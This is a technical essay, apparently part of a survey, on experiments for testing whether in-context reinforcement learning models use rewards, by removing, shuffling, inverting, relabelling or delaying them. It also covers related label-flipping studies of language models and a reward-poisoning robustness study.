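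The experimenter can instead leave the reward entries in place and block the model's attention to them. This should disturb a model less if its training hid part of the input at random, as Laskin and colleagues did to prevent overfitting. However, even that model has probably never been trained on a history with every reward missing.

Other models don't receive the reward as a separate entry that can be deleted. *Vintix* combines the previous action, the previous reward and the current observation into a single entry, and in the gridworld of *From Memories to Maps* the reward is one of 26 numbers that describe each step. In these cases, the reward has to be replaced with some number, usually zero.

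Setting rewards to zero keeps the format intact, but a zero still carries information. In Dark Room, it means that the goal is not in that cell. Suppose a random policy has visited 40 of the 81 cells, including the goal. If the rewards are deleted, the path gives no evidence about the goal, and every cell keeps a probability of 1/81, or 1.2%. If the rewards are set to zero, the 40 visited cells drop to 0% and each of the other 41 rises to 2.4%. Because the goal is in one of the visited cells, a model that follows reward should search the wrong half of the room, and may well score lower than it would with no context. In a task whose rewards are all penalties, zero is the best possible value, so it suggests that every action worked.

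Retraining asks a question about the training data. In AD, the lowest average loss that any model can reach is the entropy of the next action, given everything the model can read. Taking the rewards out of the input raises this floor by

$$H(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, a_{<t}) - H(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, a_{<t}, r_{<t}) = I(a_t ; r_{<t} \mid o_{\le t}, a_{<t}).$$

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the rewards improve a prediction that already uses the observations and actions. It can be very small once a source algorithm has found the goal and goes there episode after episode, because its path already reveals the goal.

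But a model that starts with an empty context has no such path to read. Without rewards, it will average about 0.25 points per episode in Dark Room, like any model that ignores rewards, however well it predicted the recorded histories. The test therefore has to run the retrained model in the environment, because comparing training losses could make the rewards look unimportant even when the model can't find the goal without them.

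### An action model retrained without rewards

*Vintix* ran this test on a transformer with 332 million parameters, using 11 MuJoCo tasks, most of which involve making a simulated body move, and 45 Meta-World tasks, in which a robot arm handles objects. The context holds 8,192 steps, enough for about 80 Meta-World episodes. The original model and a variant trained without rewards both started with an empty context and acted for many episodes on training tasks. The original reached 0.97 on MuJoCo and 0.95 on Meta-World, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the level of the demonstrator (the trained policy that supplied the data).

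The variant without rewards converged more slowly on Meta-World and reached lower final performance. *Vintix* calls the drop significant but gives no figure for it in the text, and does not make clear whether final performance was also lower on MuJoCo. The paper describes only one such variant, so some of the gap could be chance variation between two training runs.

The paper concludes that reward feedback is essential for effective self-improvement. "Essential" seems too strong, since a model that converges more slowly is still improving. An ED model with the same architecture also improved over successive Meta-World episodes before levelling off at about 0.8, so some of the improvement there evidently doesn't require training data that show a policy getting better.

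The way the team made its training histories limits the conclusion further. These histories don't come from a learning algorithm. The team took each demonstrator and mixed its actions with random noise,

$$a_i = (1-\epsilon_i)\,\pi_D(s_i) + \epsilon_i u_i,$$

where $\pi_D(s_i)$ is the demonstrator's action in state $s_i$, $u_i$ is a random action and $\epsilon_i$ falls from 1 to 0 over the recording. The noise level depends only on the step number, so the rewards in a recording never influenced the noise or, through it, the actions. The data contain no reward-driven learning for the model to copy. To predict the next action, the model has to work out which demonstrator it is following and how much noise remains. Rewards can help with both, but so can past observations and actions. The experiment therefore measures how useful rewards are for recognising the task and the stage of the recording,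 which is a long way from showing that the model has learned to improve a policy by trial and error.

Testing on training tasks makes it even easier for the model to recognize the task. The MuJoCo tasks differ in how many observation and action values they have, and the network uses separate input and output layers for each format, so the format alone may almost identify the task. All 45 Meta-World tasks share one format, so the model has to distinguish them by what happens during the task, and the reward can help it do so. A model that has learned 45 policies and uses the reward to choose between them would perform worse without it, and so would a model that learns from reward.

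One practical reason to test on training tasks was that the original model improved too little on new ones for removing the reward to have a measurable effect. It reached 47% of the demonstrator's level at unlocking a door and did no better than random at picking an object out of a bin. It did adapt to MuJoCo bodies under altered gravity or viscosity, but a model can infer those changes from how the body moves, without any reward.

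The follow-up paper, *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026), identifies another problem with the earlier work, which did not keep Meta-World goals in the same place from one episode to the next. A reward from a past episode could help the model identify the task, but not locate the next goal. In Dark Room, the model can use rewards to locate the goal, so the retraining test did not measure that use of reward.

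Polubarov and colleagues fixed each goal for the whole run and tested on goals that were not in the training data. Their new model, a DPT with 928 million parameters, reached 85% of the demonstrator's level from an empty context. Removing rewards would be far more informative in this setup, but the main text reports no such run. MuJoCo is poorly suited to this test because the model was already close to the demonstrator in its first episode, which left little improvement to explain.

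### Other numbers in place of the reward

*Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes close to a removal test by training an AD model on return-to-go, the total reward the agent is still supposed to collect, instead of rewards. In tasks that give reward only at the end, return-to-go stays almost constant until then, so it gives hardly any feedback about earlier steps. This variant did worse than the paper's full method. But the full method also writes its own predictions of future reward into the context, so the gap reflects the loss of both the rewards and those predictions. Isolating the effect of removing the rewards would require comparing the variant with ordinary AD.

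Another control in the same paper could be adapted to test reward. It replaces the predicted value with a fixed function of the time step, which shows how long the agent has been acting but not how well. An experimenter could replace the reward with the same kind of function and retrain the model. If the retrained model improved as much as the original, the improvement would require no information from the reward field beyond how far along the run was, as we would expect from a model that replays the usual rise from clumsy to skilled behaviour. In the paper's experiment, the version with the time-step function performed worse than the full method.

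### A map that forms without reward

*From Memories to Maps* zeroed the rewards for a different purpose, to see whether the model's internal representation of its environment depends on them. The model is a small three-layer DPT that reads a record of another agent's exploration, then receives a query state and outputs an action. One set of tasks uses a 5 by 5 grid and the other branching mazes. Each state appears as a list of ten numbers that changes between environments, so the model has to work out from the recorded steps which states are neighbours.

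The study compared how similar the model's internal activity was for each pair of states with how far apart the states were. It converted distance to similarity by $K_{ij} = \gamma^{D_{ij}}$, where $D_{ij}$ is the number of moves from state $i$ to state $j$ and $\gamma$ is 0.8 for the grid and 0.6 for the mazes. The alignment score is high when nearby states produce similar activity.

On the grid, with a context of 250 steps, setting every reward to zero hardly changed this score. In the mazes, with 800 steps, the score changed, but plots of the activity still showed the branching structure. The paper suggests that the score may be a poor measure of this coarse structure, which seems fair given how clear the branches remained.

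We should expect the result on the grid whether or not the model follows reward. A step between two states shows that they are neighbours, whatever the step earned, so changing the rewards does not change which map is correct. The model still needs the reward to choose where on the map to go. On the grid, it appears to choose its action from the direction of the goal, which cannot be worked out from the layout alone.

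In the mazes, the model's actions show that it depends on the reward. When all rewards are set to zero, the model moves back towards the root of the maze from almost every state. The full maze has 127 states, and moving towards the root is optimal in all but the 6 that lead down from the root to the reward. A model that always made this move would choose correctly in 121 of 127 states, or 95%, but could never get from the root to the reward. An experimenter who measured average accuracy over states would therefore conclude that removing the reward barely mattered, but counting how often the model reaches the reward would show that it mattered a lot.

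### Feedback that is not a number

A model can also learn from feedback when its context contains no rewards. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) replaced rewards with preferences in training and at test time. In one version, the context lists two possible actions at each step and a label showing which is better. In the other, it contains two whole trajectories and a single label. The team tested both versions on new goals in Dark Room and in a Meta-World task where a robot hand reaches for a target.

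The preference models trained with step-by-step labels nearly always did better than the policies that produced their contexts. On Dark Room, a DPT trained with rewards and optimal actions was better overall, but the preference models matched it when the context was high quality. On Meta-World, a model trained from preferences alone consistently beat the DPT. Labels for whole trajectories gave weaker results, as expected, because they provide so little feedback.

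A high-quality context already contains good behaviour that a model could imitate without using the labels, so the match on Dark Room is less impressive than it sounds. Improvement from poor contexts is better evidence that the labels matter.

Step-by-step preferences also carry more information than the rewards they replace. Dong and colleagues generate them from the hidden reward, favouring the action that would lead to more reward if the agent acted optimally afterwards. In Dark Room, a reward of 0 rules out one cell, while a preference for left over right suggests which side of the agent the goal is on, even if the agent has never been near it. So these experiments show that a model can learn from a signal that isn't a number, but not that it can learn from less information. They also mean that deleting only the numerical rewards may leave other feedback in place.

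### When improvement survives

If a model still improves after the rewards are removed, the experimenter should check whether the rest of the context reveals them. For example, if an episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds, its length reveals the success. Simulated walking tasks often end when the body falls, so episode length can also reveal failure. One way to check is to train a small classifier to predict the deleted rewards from the rest of the context. If it predicts them well, deleting the rewards removed little information.

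If the model still improves without the reward, it may be recognising the task or replaying a typical rise in skill. Replacing the earlier episodes with equally long ones from another task of the same format helps to distinguish these explanations. Replay is the likelier explanation if the model keeps improving. If the improvement disappears, this suggests that the model was using the original episodes to identify the task.

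Comparing deletion with zeroing on the same contexts is also informative. For example, a Dark Room context might come from a half-trained agent that lingers near the goal. With the rewards deleted, a model may still head for the place where the agent lingered. If it goes elsewhere when the rewards are zero, it is probably using rewards when they are present and relying on the path when they are missing. If it heads for the same place in both cases, the rewards have little influence on that choice, but they may still matter in contexts from a random policy, where the path doesn't reveal the goal.

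## Shuffling and inverting the rewards

Removing the rewards can only lower a model's performance or leave it unchanged. False rewards allow a more specific test because they can make a particular wrong action look best. If the model takes that action, it is following the displayed rewards. This result is easier to interpret than a drop in performance.

### What each change preserves

Suppose a Dark Room context contains four episodes of 20 steps, and six of its 80 rewards are 1s. The usual ways of falsifying those rewards have quite different effects.

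| Change | Number of 1s displayed | Return of each episode | Link between actions and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle within each episode | 6 | Unchanged | Broken inside episodes |
| Shuffle across all 80 steps | 6 | Changed | Broken |
| Fresh draws, 1 with probability 6/80 | 6 on average | Changed | Broken |
| Fresh draws, 1 with probability 1/2 | 40 on average | Changed | Broken |
| Inversion | 74 | 20 minus the true count | Reversed |

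Replacing the rewards with fair coin flips breaks the link between actions and rewards, but it also makes it look as if half the steps in the room are rewarded, and either could cause a change in the model's behaviour. Drawing the rewards at random with the context's original rate of 1s avoids most of this problem, although the number of 1s in a single context may still range from about 2 to 11. Shuffling the original rewards keeps that number exactly the same.

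Inverting the rewards preserves the link between actions and rewards, so anyone who knows about the inversion can recover every true reward. This is impossible after a shuffle. A model that treats inverted rewards as true should therefore consistently favor worse actions, whereas shuffled rewards give it no consistent direction.

In a closed loop, the experimenter can't shuffle rewards that the model hasn't earned yet. The practical substitute is to draw a new random reward at each step. Each reward should stay fixed once it enters the context, because otherwise the model's reward history would change at every step.

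### How far to shuffle

Shuffling rewards within an episode doesn't change the episode's return. A model can still imitate the episodes with high returns, or use the rising returns to estimate how far the run has progressed. If it improves as much as it does with the original rewards, its improvement didn't depend on which steps earned the reward, but it may still have depended on the returns.

Shuffling rewards within an episode also changes a successful episode very little. An agent that reaches the goal on its fourth step and stays there earns a 1 on 17 of its 20 steps. After the shuffle, an average of 14.5 of those 1s still fall on steps at the goal. If the agent earned nothing in the other three episodes and the experimenter shuffles across all 80 steps, the average drops to about 3.6.

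Another option is to replace a run's rewards with those from a run on a different task. This preserves the typical learning pattern of rare rewards at first and common ones later, so a model that uses rewards only as a sign of progress should improve as usual. But the swap can fail completely on late episodes in Dark Room. If the other agent's goal was six steps away, its rewards begin on step 6 and continue to the end. By then the first agent is already at its own goal, so all 15 of the substituted 1s still reward the correct cell. Contexts from a random policy avoid most of this overlap.

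Shuffling the order of whole episodes differs from shuffling rewards, because every reward stays with its action. *ReLIC* (2024) shuffled episodes while training an agent for simulated indoor environments, to give it more varied contexts. The final success rate was 3% lower without the shuffling, but this comparison doesn't test whether the agent needs correct rewards.

All these shuffles can also produce contexts that are impossible in the original task. In Dark Room, the same cell may give a reward on one visit and not on the next. This is less of a problem in a bandit task with random rewards, since almost any sequence of rewards could have occurred.

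### Worse than chance

When the displayed rewards are inverted, a model that follows them should do worse than chance on the scored reward, while a model that can't interpret its context should fall only to chance. In a five-armed bandit where each arm's average reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the expected reward is 0.83 for the best arm, 0.50 for a random choice and 0.17 for the worst arm. A model that follows the inverted rewards well should therefore settle near 0.17, and one that can't interpret its context should average about 0.50.

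Chance here means the score of random actions, which the experimenter should calculate or measure. The model's score without context can't always be used instead, because the model may already know something about the task. Kwon and colleagues tested prompted language models with flipped rewards. They expected a model that followed the rewards to fall to or below the no-context baseline, but their models stayed well above it.

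Testing the prediction also requires a task where a model can score clearly below chance. In Dark Room, a model that ignores rewards averages about 0.25 points per episode, but its scores can be very uneven. For example, a model that gets stuck in one cell scores 20 if that cell is the goal and 0 for the other 80 possible goals. A model that follows rewards and avoids the goal also scores 0, so the two would get the same score in nearly every task.

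An AD model may be learning from reward even if its score doesn't fall below chance when the rewards are inverted, since it may improve only a little on the behaviour in its context. The source algorithm's score with the same inverted rewards shows how far below chance the model can reasonably be expected to score.

### The precedent of random and flipped labels

These methods come from research on how language models learn from labelled examples in a prompt. The prompt might contain several film reviews, each marked positive or negative, followed by a review for the model to classify. The experimenter can falsify the labels without changing the reviews, much as a reward intervention changes the rewards but keeps the actions the same.

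*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) compared correct labels, random labels and no examples. The experiments used six language models, each with two ways of making predictions, on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples per prompt. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The drop was even smaller when the random labels followed the true proportions of each class, which corresponds to keeping the number of 1s fixed in a reward context.

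The team then examined what the examples did contribute. Replacing the example texts with unrelated ones usually lowered performance by 3 to 16 points. For models that predicted the label directly, replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points. The examples seemed to help by showing what kind of text to expect, which labels were available and how to format an answer. This resembles the task-recognition explanation of in-context reinforcement learning.

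Random labels remove information without pushing the model towards a particular wrong answer. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped an increasing share of the labels in two-class tasks and scored the models against the true answers. With half the labels flipped, the examples carry no information. With all of them flipped, a model that was right 80% of the time should be right 20% of the time if it follows the examples perfectly. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was clearly following the false labels. Smaller models changed little and often stayed above chance, while the GPT-3 models fell to about chance but not significantly below it. Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models could override what they had learned before.

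Later work changed both conclusions. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label test with prompts of every length up to the models' limits. They measured both accuracy and the probability that a model gave to the correct label. Where correctly labelled examples helped, random labels almost always made the predictions worse, and the largest model, LLaMa-2-70B, did worse on all nine tasks.

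They suggest four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect. Accuracy hides changes in confidence, 16 examples are too few, only one of the earlier models had more than 20 billion parameters, and some scores were already close to chance. The first two apply directly to reward tests, because a model can shift a lot of probability away from an action and still choose it, and the effect of false rewards may grow as the context fills.

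Kossen and colleagues also asked models to tell which of two researchers had written a private message, a task no model could have known from training. Almost every model did better than guessing, so those models must have learned from the labels. When the labels were flipped, both large and small models could partly learn the new rule, which contradicts the claim that small models ignore flipped labels. But their predictions stayed less certain than with normal labels and stopped improving, as if the old meanings of the words still had some influence.

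A result at chance can therefore have more than one explanation. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight examples, one 8-billion-parameter model classified 92.5% of film reviews correctly with true labels and 47.4% with inverted ones. It had scored 90.4% without examples, so the inverted labels had a large effect even though accuracy fell only slightly below chance. When recognising duplicate questions, the same model's accuracy rose from 40.6% without examples to 71.6% with inverted labels, so the examples evidently helped in some way other than by supplying correct labels.

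Krishna Kumar's main claim is that the models never override the usual meaning of a label. The evidence for it is an "override rate" of exactly zero, but the rate had to be zero because a prediction counts as an override only if it matches both the true label and the inverted label, which always differ. The accuracies are still informative.

Flipping can also reveal learning that randomising misses. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), two models of just over a billion parameters did little better with correct labels than with random ones. But when the experimenters flipped the labels and scored answers against the flipped versions, all the models, including these two, learned the new rule on text-understanding tasks. The two small models may have gained little from correct labels because they already knew the usual rule. Similarly, randomising rewards may have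 little effect on a model that already acts well from prior knowledge, even if it can use rewards.

A model trained from scratch on Dark Room has no everyday meanings to override, but it can pick up preferences from its training tasks. In Laskin and colleagues' ten-armed bandit, for example, the better rewards were under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and under even-numbered arms 95% of the time in the test. A model that ignored its rewards and kept choosing odd arms would do worse than chance, even though none of the rewards were false. The AD model handled the change better than RL², which is hard to explain unless it was using the rewards.

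### Moving the goal instead

Reversing a binary label makes a specific other answer correct, and reversing the rewards of a two-armed bandit similarly makes the other arm the better choice. In Dark Room, inverting the rewards means that every cell except the goal gives a reward, instead of one specific alternative. Inverted rewards are also unlike anything in training.

From the centre of the room, moving in any direction or staying still gives the same reward, unless the goal is within one step. Even an agent that follows reward perfectly has no clear choice there, so an agent's next action is almost no evidence of whether it followed the reward.

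Relabelling the history with another goal on the agent's path avoids both problems. Suppose a random policy walks for one 20-step episode in a room whose centre is (0, 0). It stands on the true goal, (2, 1), at steps 6 and 7, and on another cell, (−1, −2), at steps 14 and 15. The original context has rewards of 1 at steps 6 and 7, the relabelled context has them at steps 14 and 15, and all other rewards are 0. Both contexts have the same path and the same number of 1s, and each describes a possible task. A new episode then begins at the centre.

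| Model | Next move, original rewards | Next move, relabelled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-follower | Right or up | Left or down |
| Goal-copying rule | Right or up | Left or down |
| Imitator | The path's opening moves | The same opening moves |

The second cell is on the opposite side of the centre so that the next action can distinguish the two goals. If both goals were up and to one side, a move up would fit either of them. The path also spent two steps on each cell, so an imitator that tends towards the most visited places would not favour either one.

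If the model continues for a whole episode, the environment has to keep giving reward at the false goal. Otherwise the model will receive a 0 when it arrives, and leaving would be a reasonable response. Both goal cells are three steps from the centre, so a reward-follower that goes straight to the rewarded one and stays there gets a scored reward of 18 in the original task. In the relabelled task, it gets a displayed reward of 18 and a scored reward of 0. An imitator that retraces the path gets a scored reward of 2 in both tasks. A confused model may also score 0 after relabelling, but there is no reason to expect it to head for (−1, −2).

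A path that covers 12 different cells can supply 12 tests, because the experimenter can make each cell the goal in turn. A model that follows reward should finish at the goal every time, whereas an imitator that always finishes in the same place will match the goal in only one of the 12 tests.

After relabelling, a model that follows reward and a model that uses the goal-copying rule both go to the place where the reward appeared, so success here rules out pure imitation but doesn't show that the model has learned a general algorithm. A room with two goals of different value would be a harder test. If the path visits the larger reward first and the smaller one last, a model using the copying rule would return to the smaller reward, while a better learner would go to the larger. But a model could pass that test with a slightly longer rule, "return to where the largest reward appeared".

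### When an attacker chooses the false rewards

Research on security provides a more extensive test. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, trained attackers to falsify the rewards that a DPT receives while it acts. Their main task was a five-armed bandit with 500 pulls, with each arm's average payout set randomly between 0 and 1. On each pull, the agent had a 40% chance of being given a false reward, equal to the true reward plus a fixed shift for that arm. The attacker learned by trial and error which shifts most reduced the agent's true reward. A penalty limited the shifts' overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares) to about 3.

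The comparison included Thompson sampling, UCB and versions of both designed to resist false rewards. The team also trained a DPT, called AT-DPT, against attackers, with the correct action as its training target. The score is regret, the true reward the agent lost by not always choosing the best arm, so lower is better. The last column shows each agent's regret against an attacker trained on the same kind of agent.

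| Agent | True rewards | Random shifts | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.2 | 33.9 | 92.5 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.1 | 88.1 |
| Robust UCB | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |
| AT-DPT | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |

The harm to the ordinary DPT is evidence that it uses reward. It started with an empty context, so if it ignored rewards it would have had the same regret in every column, about 167 on average. Random shifts under the same limit did less harm than the attacker's, so the effect depended on which arms the false rewards favoured, as we would expect if the model was comparing the arms' rewards. Unfamiliar values might still explain some of the damage, since the shifts could push rewards well outside their normal range.

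None of these agents did worse than chance, though the attackers could in principle have caused this. Adding 3 to the false rewards of the worst arm raises its average displayed reward by 1.2, enough to make it look better than any other arm. An agent that always chose it would have a regret of about 333. The trained attackers apparently didn't learn this strategy. The study therefore shows that false rewards cause harm, but it doesn't test well whether they can push an agent below chance.

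In a smaller comparison in the appendix, which is especially relevant to AD, Sasnauskas and colleagues distilled Thompson sampling into a transformer and exposed both to attackers trained against the DPT. The distilled model had a regret of 84.5, compared with 97.8 for Thompson sampling. With random shifts, the regrets were 35.5 and 34.4, respectively. The model and its source algorithm responded similarly to false rewards, which is better evidence of distillation than similar performance with true rewards would be. Evidence that they chose the same wrong arms would be stronger still.

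The team also tested Darkroom2, a 5 by 5 room with one goal that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives 2. Such a room could help separate goal-copying from more general learning, but they used it only to measure the effect of attacks. Over 200 steps, an attacker reduced the DPT's average total reward from 306.8 to 143.5. An agent that ignored the rewards would have averaged about 24, assuming randomly placed goals, so the DPT was still getting a lot of useful information from its context.

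### Insensitivity after robust training

AT-DPT performed only slightly worse when an attacker falsified 40% of its rewards, but it was still using them. It started with an empty context and reached a regret of 24.2, which it could not have done in this bandit without using the rewards. Its training had taught it to find the best arm despite misleading information. It did no better than the ordinary DPT against random shifts, so it seems to have learned to handle the attackers' particular patterns.

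Results from a related bandit, whose ten arms share structure, support this reading. AT-DPT's regret was 1.4 when an attacker falsified 20% of the rewards and 3.9 when all the rewards were true. The false rewards may have helped it. An attacker usually tries to make the best arm look bad, and a model that has seen many such attacks could recognise the pattern and work out which arm is best.

Training can also make language models less sensitive to false labels. In Min and colleagues' study, random labels lowered the score of MetaICL, a model with extra training on learning from examples, by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. They concluded that this training had made it more likely to ignore how the examples matched texts with labels. Wei and colleagues found that when every label was flipped, Google's ordinary PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but the Flan-PaLM models, which had extra training on following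 instructions, did not fall below chance. Yet Flan-PaLM learned arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" better than PaLM did, so it could still learn from labels even though it was less likely to adopt reversed meanings for familiar words.

An experimenter should check whether training included false, noisy or missing rewards before interpreting a small effect. If it did, falsifying some of the rewards mostly tests how well the model can correct them. Relabelling every reward in the history to fit another possible goal is a better test of whether the model uses rewards, because no true rewards remain for it to recover.

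## Delaying the rewards

Unlike shuffled and inverted rewards, a delayed reward is true, but it appears beside an action that didn't earn it. A learner can use it only by working out which earlier action did, which is called credit assignment. This is easy with an immediate reward, which appears beside the action that earned it. The goal-copying rule depends on this timing in Dark Room, where the agent is standing on the goal when the 1 appears.

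Credit assignment is easy to confuse with memory. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, define a length for each. Memory length is how far back in the history an agent's next action depends on. Credit assignment length is how long the best action takes to pay off. If $G_n(h, a)$ is the expected reward over the next $n$ steps when the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$, it is the smallest $n$ for which

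$$G_n(h, a^*) > G_n(h, a')$$

for a best action $a^*$ and every worse action $a'$.

Ni and colleagues built two mazes to separate memory from credit assignment. In the Passive T-Maze, the agent sees at the start which way to turn at the far end of a corridor, so it only has to remember. In the Active T-Maze, it must first step backwards to see which way to turn, and that step earns no reward until the end. Transformer agents solved the passive maze at a length of 1,500 steps but failed the active one at 250. Evidently, a long memory isn't enough for credit assignment. But the team trained new agents for each length, so the algorithm that updated the weights had to assign the credit. *AMAGO* (2023), which trained in-context agents by reinforcement learning, also found no significant benefit from a transformer in the active maze, and gave the same reason. Neither result shows whether a model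 with fixed weights can assign credit within its context.

### Three ways to delay a reward

The simplest change is to show every reward $d$ steps late, so that the displayed reward at step $t$ is $r_{t-d}$. The context must not reveal which action earned each reward. Research on delayed feedback in bandits often gives the learner this information. In *Neural Contextual Bandits Under Delayed Feedback Constraints* (2025), each late reward comes with the time of the action that earned it, and *Efficient Optimal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2011) gives its algorithm the length of the delay. In either case, the learner only needs to keep records to match each reward to its action.

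Another option is to give all the reward at the end of the episode. Like shuffling within an episode, this preserves the returns, so a model can do well by repeating its best episode without knowing which step mattered. *Decision Transformer* (2021), which trains a transformer to choose actions that lead to a requested return, illustrates the problem. The study used recordings of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and compared training on the original rewards with training on rewards moved to the last step. It did this for both the transformer and CQL, a method that estimates the value of actions from step-by-step updates. On the scale below, 100 is expert performance.

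| Training data | Decision Transformer, immediate | Decision Transformer, delayed | CQL, immediate | CQL, delayed | Imitating the best episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | 107.6 | 107.3 | 111.0 | 9.0 | 102.6 |
| Medium | 67.6 | 60.7 | 58.0 | 5.2 | 65.9 |
| Medium, replay | 82.7 | 78.5 | 48.6 | 2.0 | 70.6 |

Much of this robustness can be explained without credit assignment inside the episode. As the last column shows, imitating only the high-return episodes does nearly as well, and better on one dataset. The robustness may also not extend far, since *From Path Signatures to Sequential Modeling* (2026) reports that delay heavily affects both methods on HalfCheetah, another simulated body.

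The reward can also come so late that the action has already left the context. If the context holds $c$ steps and the reward is delayed by $d$ steps, the action and its reward are in the context together for only $c-d$ steps. In an 80-step context, a three-step delay leaves 77 steps in which to connect them, and a 60-step delay leaves 20, the length of one Dark Room episode. If the delay is 80 steps or more, no model that reads only its context can connect them, so a failure at those delays is due to limited memory.

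Delays equal to a whole number of episodes are a bad choice. If an agent reaches the goal on step 4 of every episode and stays, rewards that come 20 or 80 steps late appear when it is back on the goal, so the delay changes almost nothing.

### A three-step delay in Dark Room

The same thing can happen with a short delay. Suppose the goal gives a reward on every step the agent spends there, and the context holds a 20-step episode in which the agent arrives on step 4 and stays. It earns rewards on steps 4 to 20. With a three-step delay, the last three rewards fall after the end of the episode, where the experimenter can drop them, and the other 14 appear on steps 7 to 20. The agent is at the goal on all of those steps, so the goal-copying rule still leads to the right cell.

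Giving the reward only once removes this protection, provided the agent moves on after reaching the goal. In this example, the centre of the room is at (0, 0) and the goal is at (1, 0). In two past episodes, the agent sets off to the left, wanders round to the goal and leaves it by a different route each time. The table lists the agent's positions, counting back from the moment the delayed reward appeared.

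| Steps before the reward appeared | First episode | Second episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 2) | (0, −2) |
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, −2) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 4 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| 5 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |

A new episode begins at the centre. The goal-copying rule leads down to (0, −2), three cells from the goal. An imitator repeats the usual opening move and goes left, while a learner that assigns credit correctly goes right. The learner only needs to know beforehand that the delay is constant. It can work out the length of the delay because counting back three steps gives the same cell in both episodes, and no other count does.

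Random policies produce many contexts like this. If an agent chooses among its five actions at random and stays clear of the walls, its late reward appears on the goal 10% of the time, one cell away 38%, two cells away 29% and three cells away 22%. The experimenter should leave out the cases where the reward appears on the goal, because copying and credit assignment then lead to the same place.

These figures also apply when the goal gives a reward on every step, so that version hides the error only if the agent stays at the goal. A copier that starts with an empty context and walks straight across the goal will receive its first reward of 1 a few steps later and settle in the wrong cell.

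### The claim that algorithm distillation assigns credit

Laskin and colleagues base their claim about credit assignment on the version of Dark Room that gives a reward on every step. They argue that the model receives only single-step rewards, never an episode's return, and still maximises the return. This argument would be persuasive if the reward came some time after the decision that led to it.

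Rewards in Dark Room are somewhat delayed, since the agent may need 8 steps to reach the goal. By Ni and colleagues' definition, the credit assignment length is up to 8 once the goal is known. The source algorithm starts with random weights and has to learn that the early steps toward the goal were worth taking. The distilled model's task is easier because its training data show agents walking to cells all over the same grid. It can learn the routes in training and take only the destination from its context.

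The larger room with a single reward is no better as a test of credit assignment, because the agent receives the reward as soon as it arrives. Laskin and colleagues make the same claim about their bandit, where each reward immediately follows the pull that earned it.

Dark Key-to-Door could have tested in-context reinforcement learning with delayed rewards. It is adapted from the Key-to-Door task that *Decision Transformer* used, in which the agent gets a reward only at the door, and only if it picked up the key two rooms earlier. Laskin and colleagues added a reward for the key, which removed the delay. Even the original task can be solved by copying successful walks, since they all include picking up the key. After training on 10,000 random walks, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, while a model that imitated only the successful walks succeeded 95.1% of the time.

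Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) repeat this claim in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, concluding from Dark Room and Dark Key-to-Door that their model learns to assign credit in context. A delay test would check this directly, because the model would have to use rewards whose timing doesn't show which action earned them.

### Why a failure is ambiguous

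Success with delayed rewards would rule out the plain copying rule, but failure is much harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues derive what a perfectly trained AD model does with a history $x_t$:

$$\pi(a_t \mid x_t) = \sum_M P(M \mid x_t)\, P(a_t \mid x_t, M),$$

where $M$ runs over the training tasks. The model weighs each task by how well it fits the history, then acts as the source algorithm would act in that task.

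Suppose every training task gave its reward immediately. After the first episode in the table, the only training task that fits has its goal at (0, 2), so the perfect model heads there, as the copier does. After the second episode, no training task fits, because the reward has appeared in two different places. The formula covers only histories that could occur in training, so it makes no prediction from this point. A model could therefore distil its source algorithm perfectly and still fail because its training included no delayed rewards.

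Running the source algorithm with the same delay gives a useful comparison. Many algorithms spread each reward over the actions that led up to it, and *Expected Eligibility Traces* (2020) explains that such multistep updates speed up credit assignment. A setting called $\lambda$ controls how far back the reward spreads. With discount factor $\gamma$, an action $k$ steps before the reward gets roughly $(\gamma\lambda)^k$ as much direct credit as the action right before it. Laskin and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$ for A3C in the grid environments, so an action three steps back gets about 83% as much. The algorithm behind their Watermaze histories used 0.9 and 0.75, which gives about 31%. A three-step delay should therefore hardly slow A3C but could slow the Watermaze algorithm considerably.

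The effect of a delay also depends on the task. *Learning From the Past with Cascading Eligibility Traces* (2025) tested agents that learn by updating their weights and whose record of past actions blurs over time. The agents could still solve two simple control tasks with long delays. In a task with image observations, they performed at most half as well as an agent with a perfect record, even at the shortest delay. The source algorithm therefore has to run in the same environment as the distilled model.

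If A3C learns despite the delay and the distilled model doesn't, the model has not copied A3C's way of learning in a form that works outside its training conditions. It might have done so with different training. Transformers can extract some information about single steps from late rewards. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) trained one to predict an episode's return, used its attention to estimate credit for each step, and found the estimates useful. So the other comparison should be with a model of the same design trained on varied delays.

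To make that model's training data, the experimenter has to train the source algorithm again with delayed rewards. Shifting the rewards in old recordings wouldn't work, because the recorded agent responded to its rewards when they originally arrived, so its path would reveal the goal before the delayed reward did.

### The nearest experiment, and a proposal

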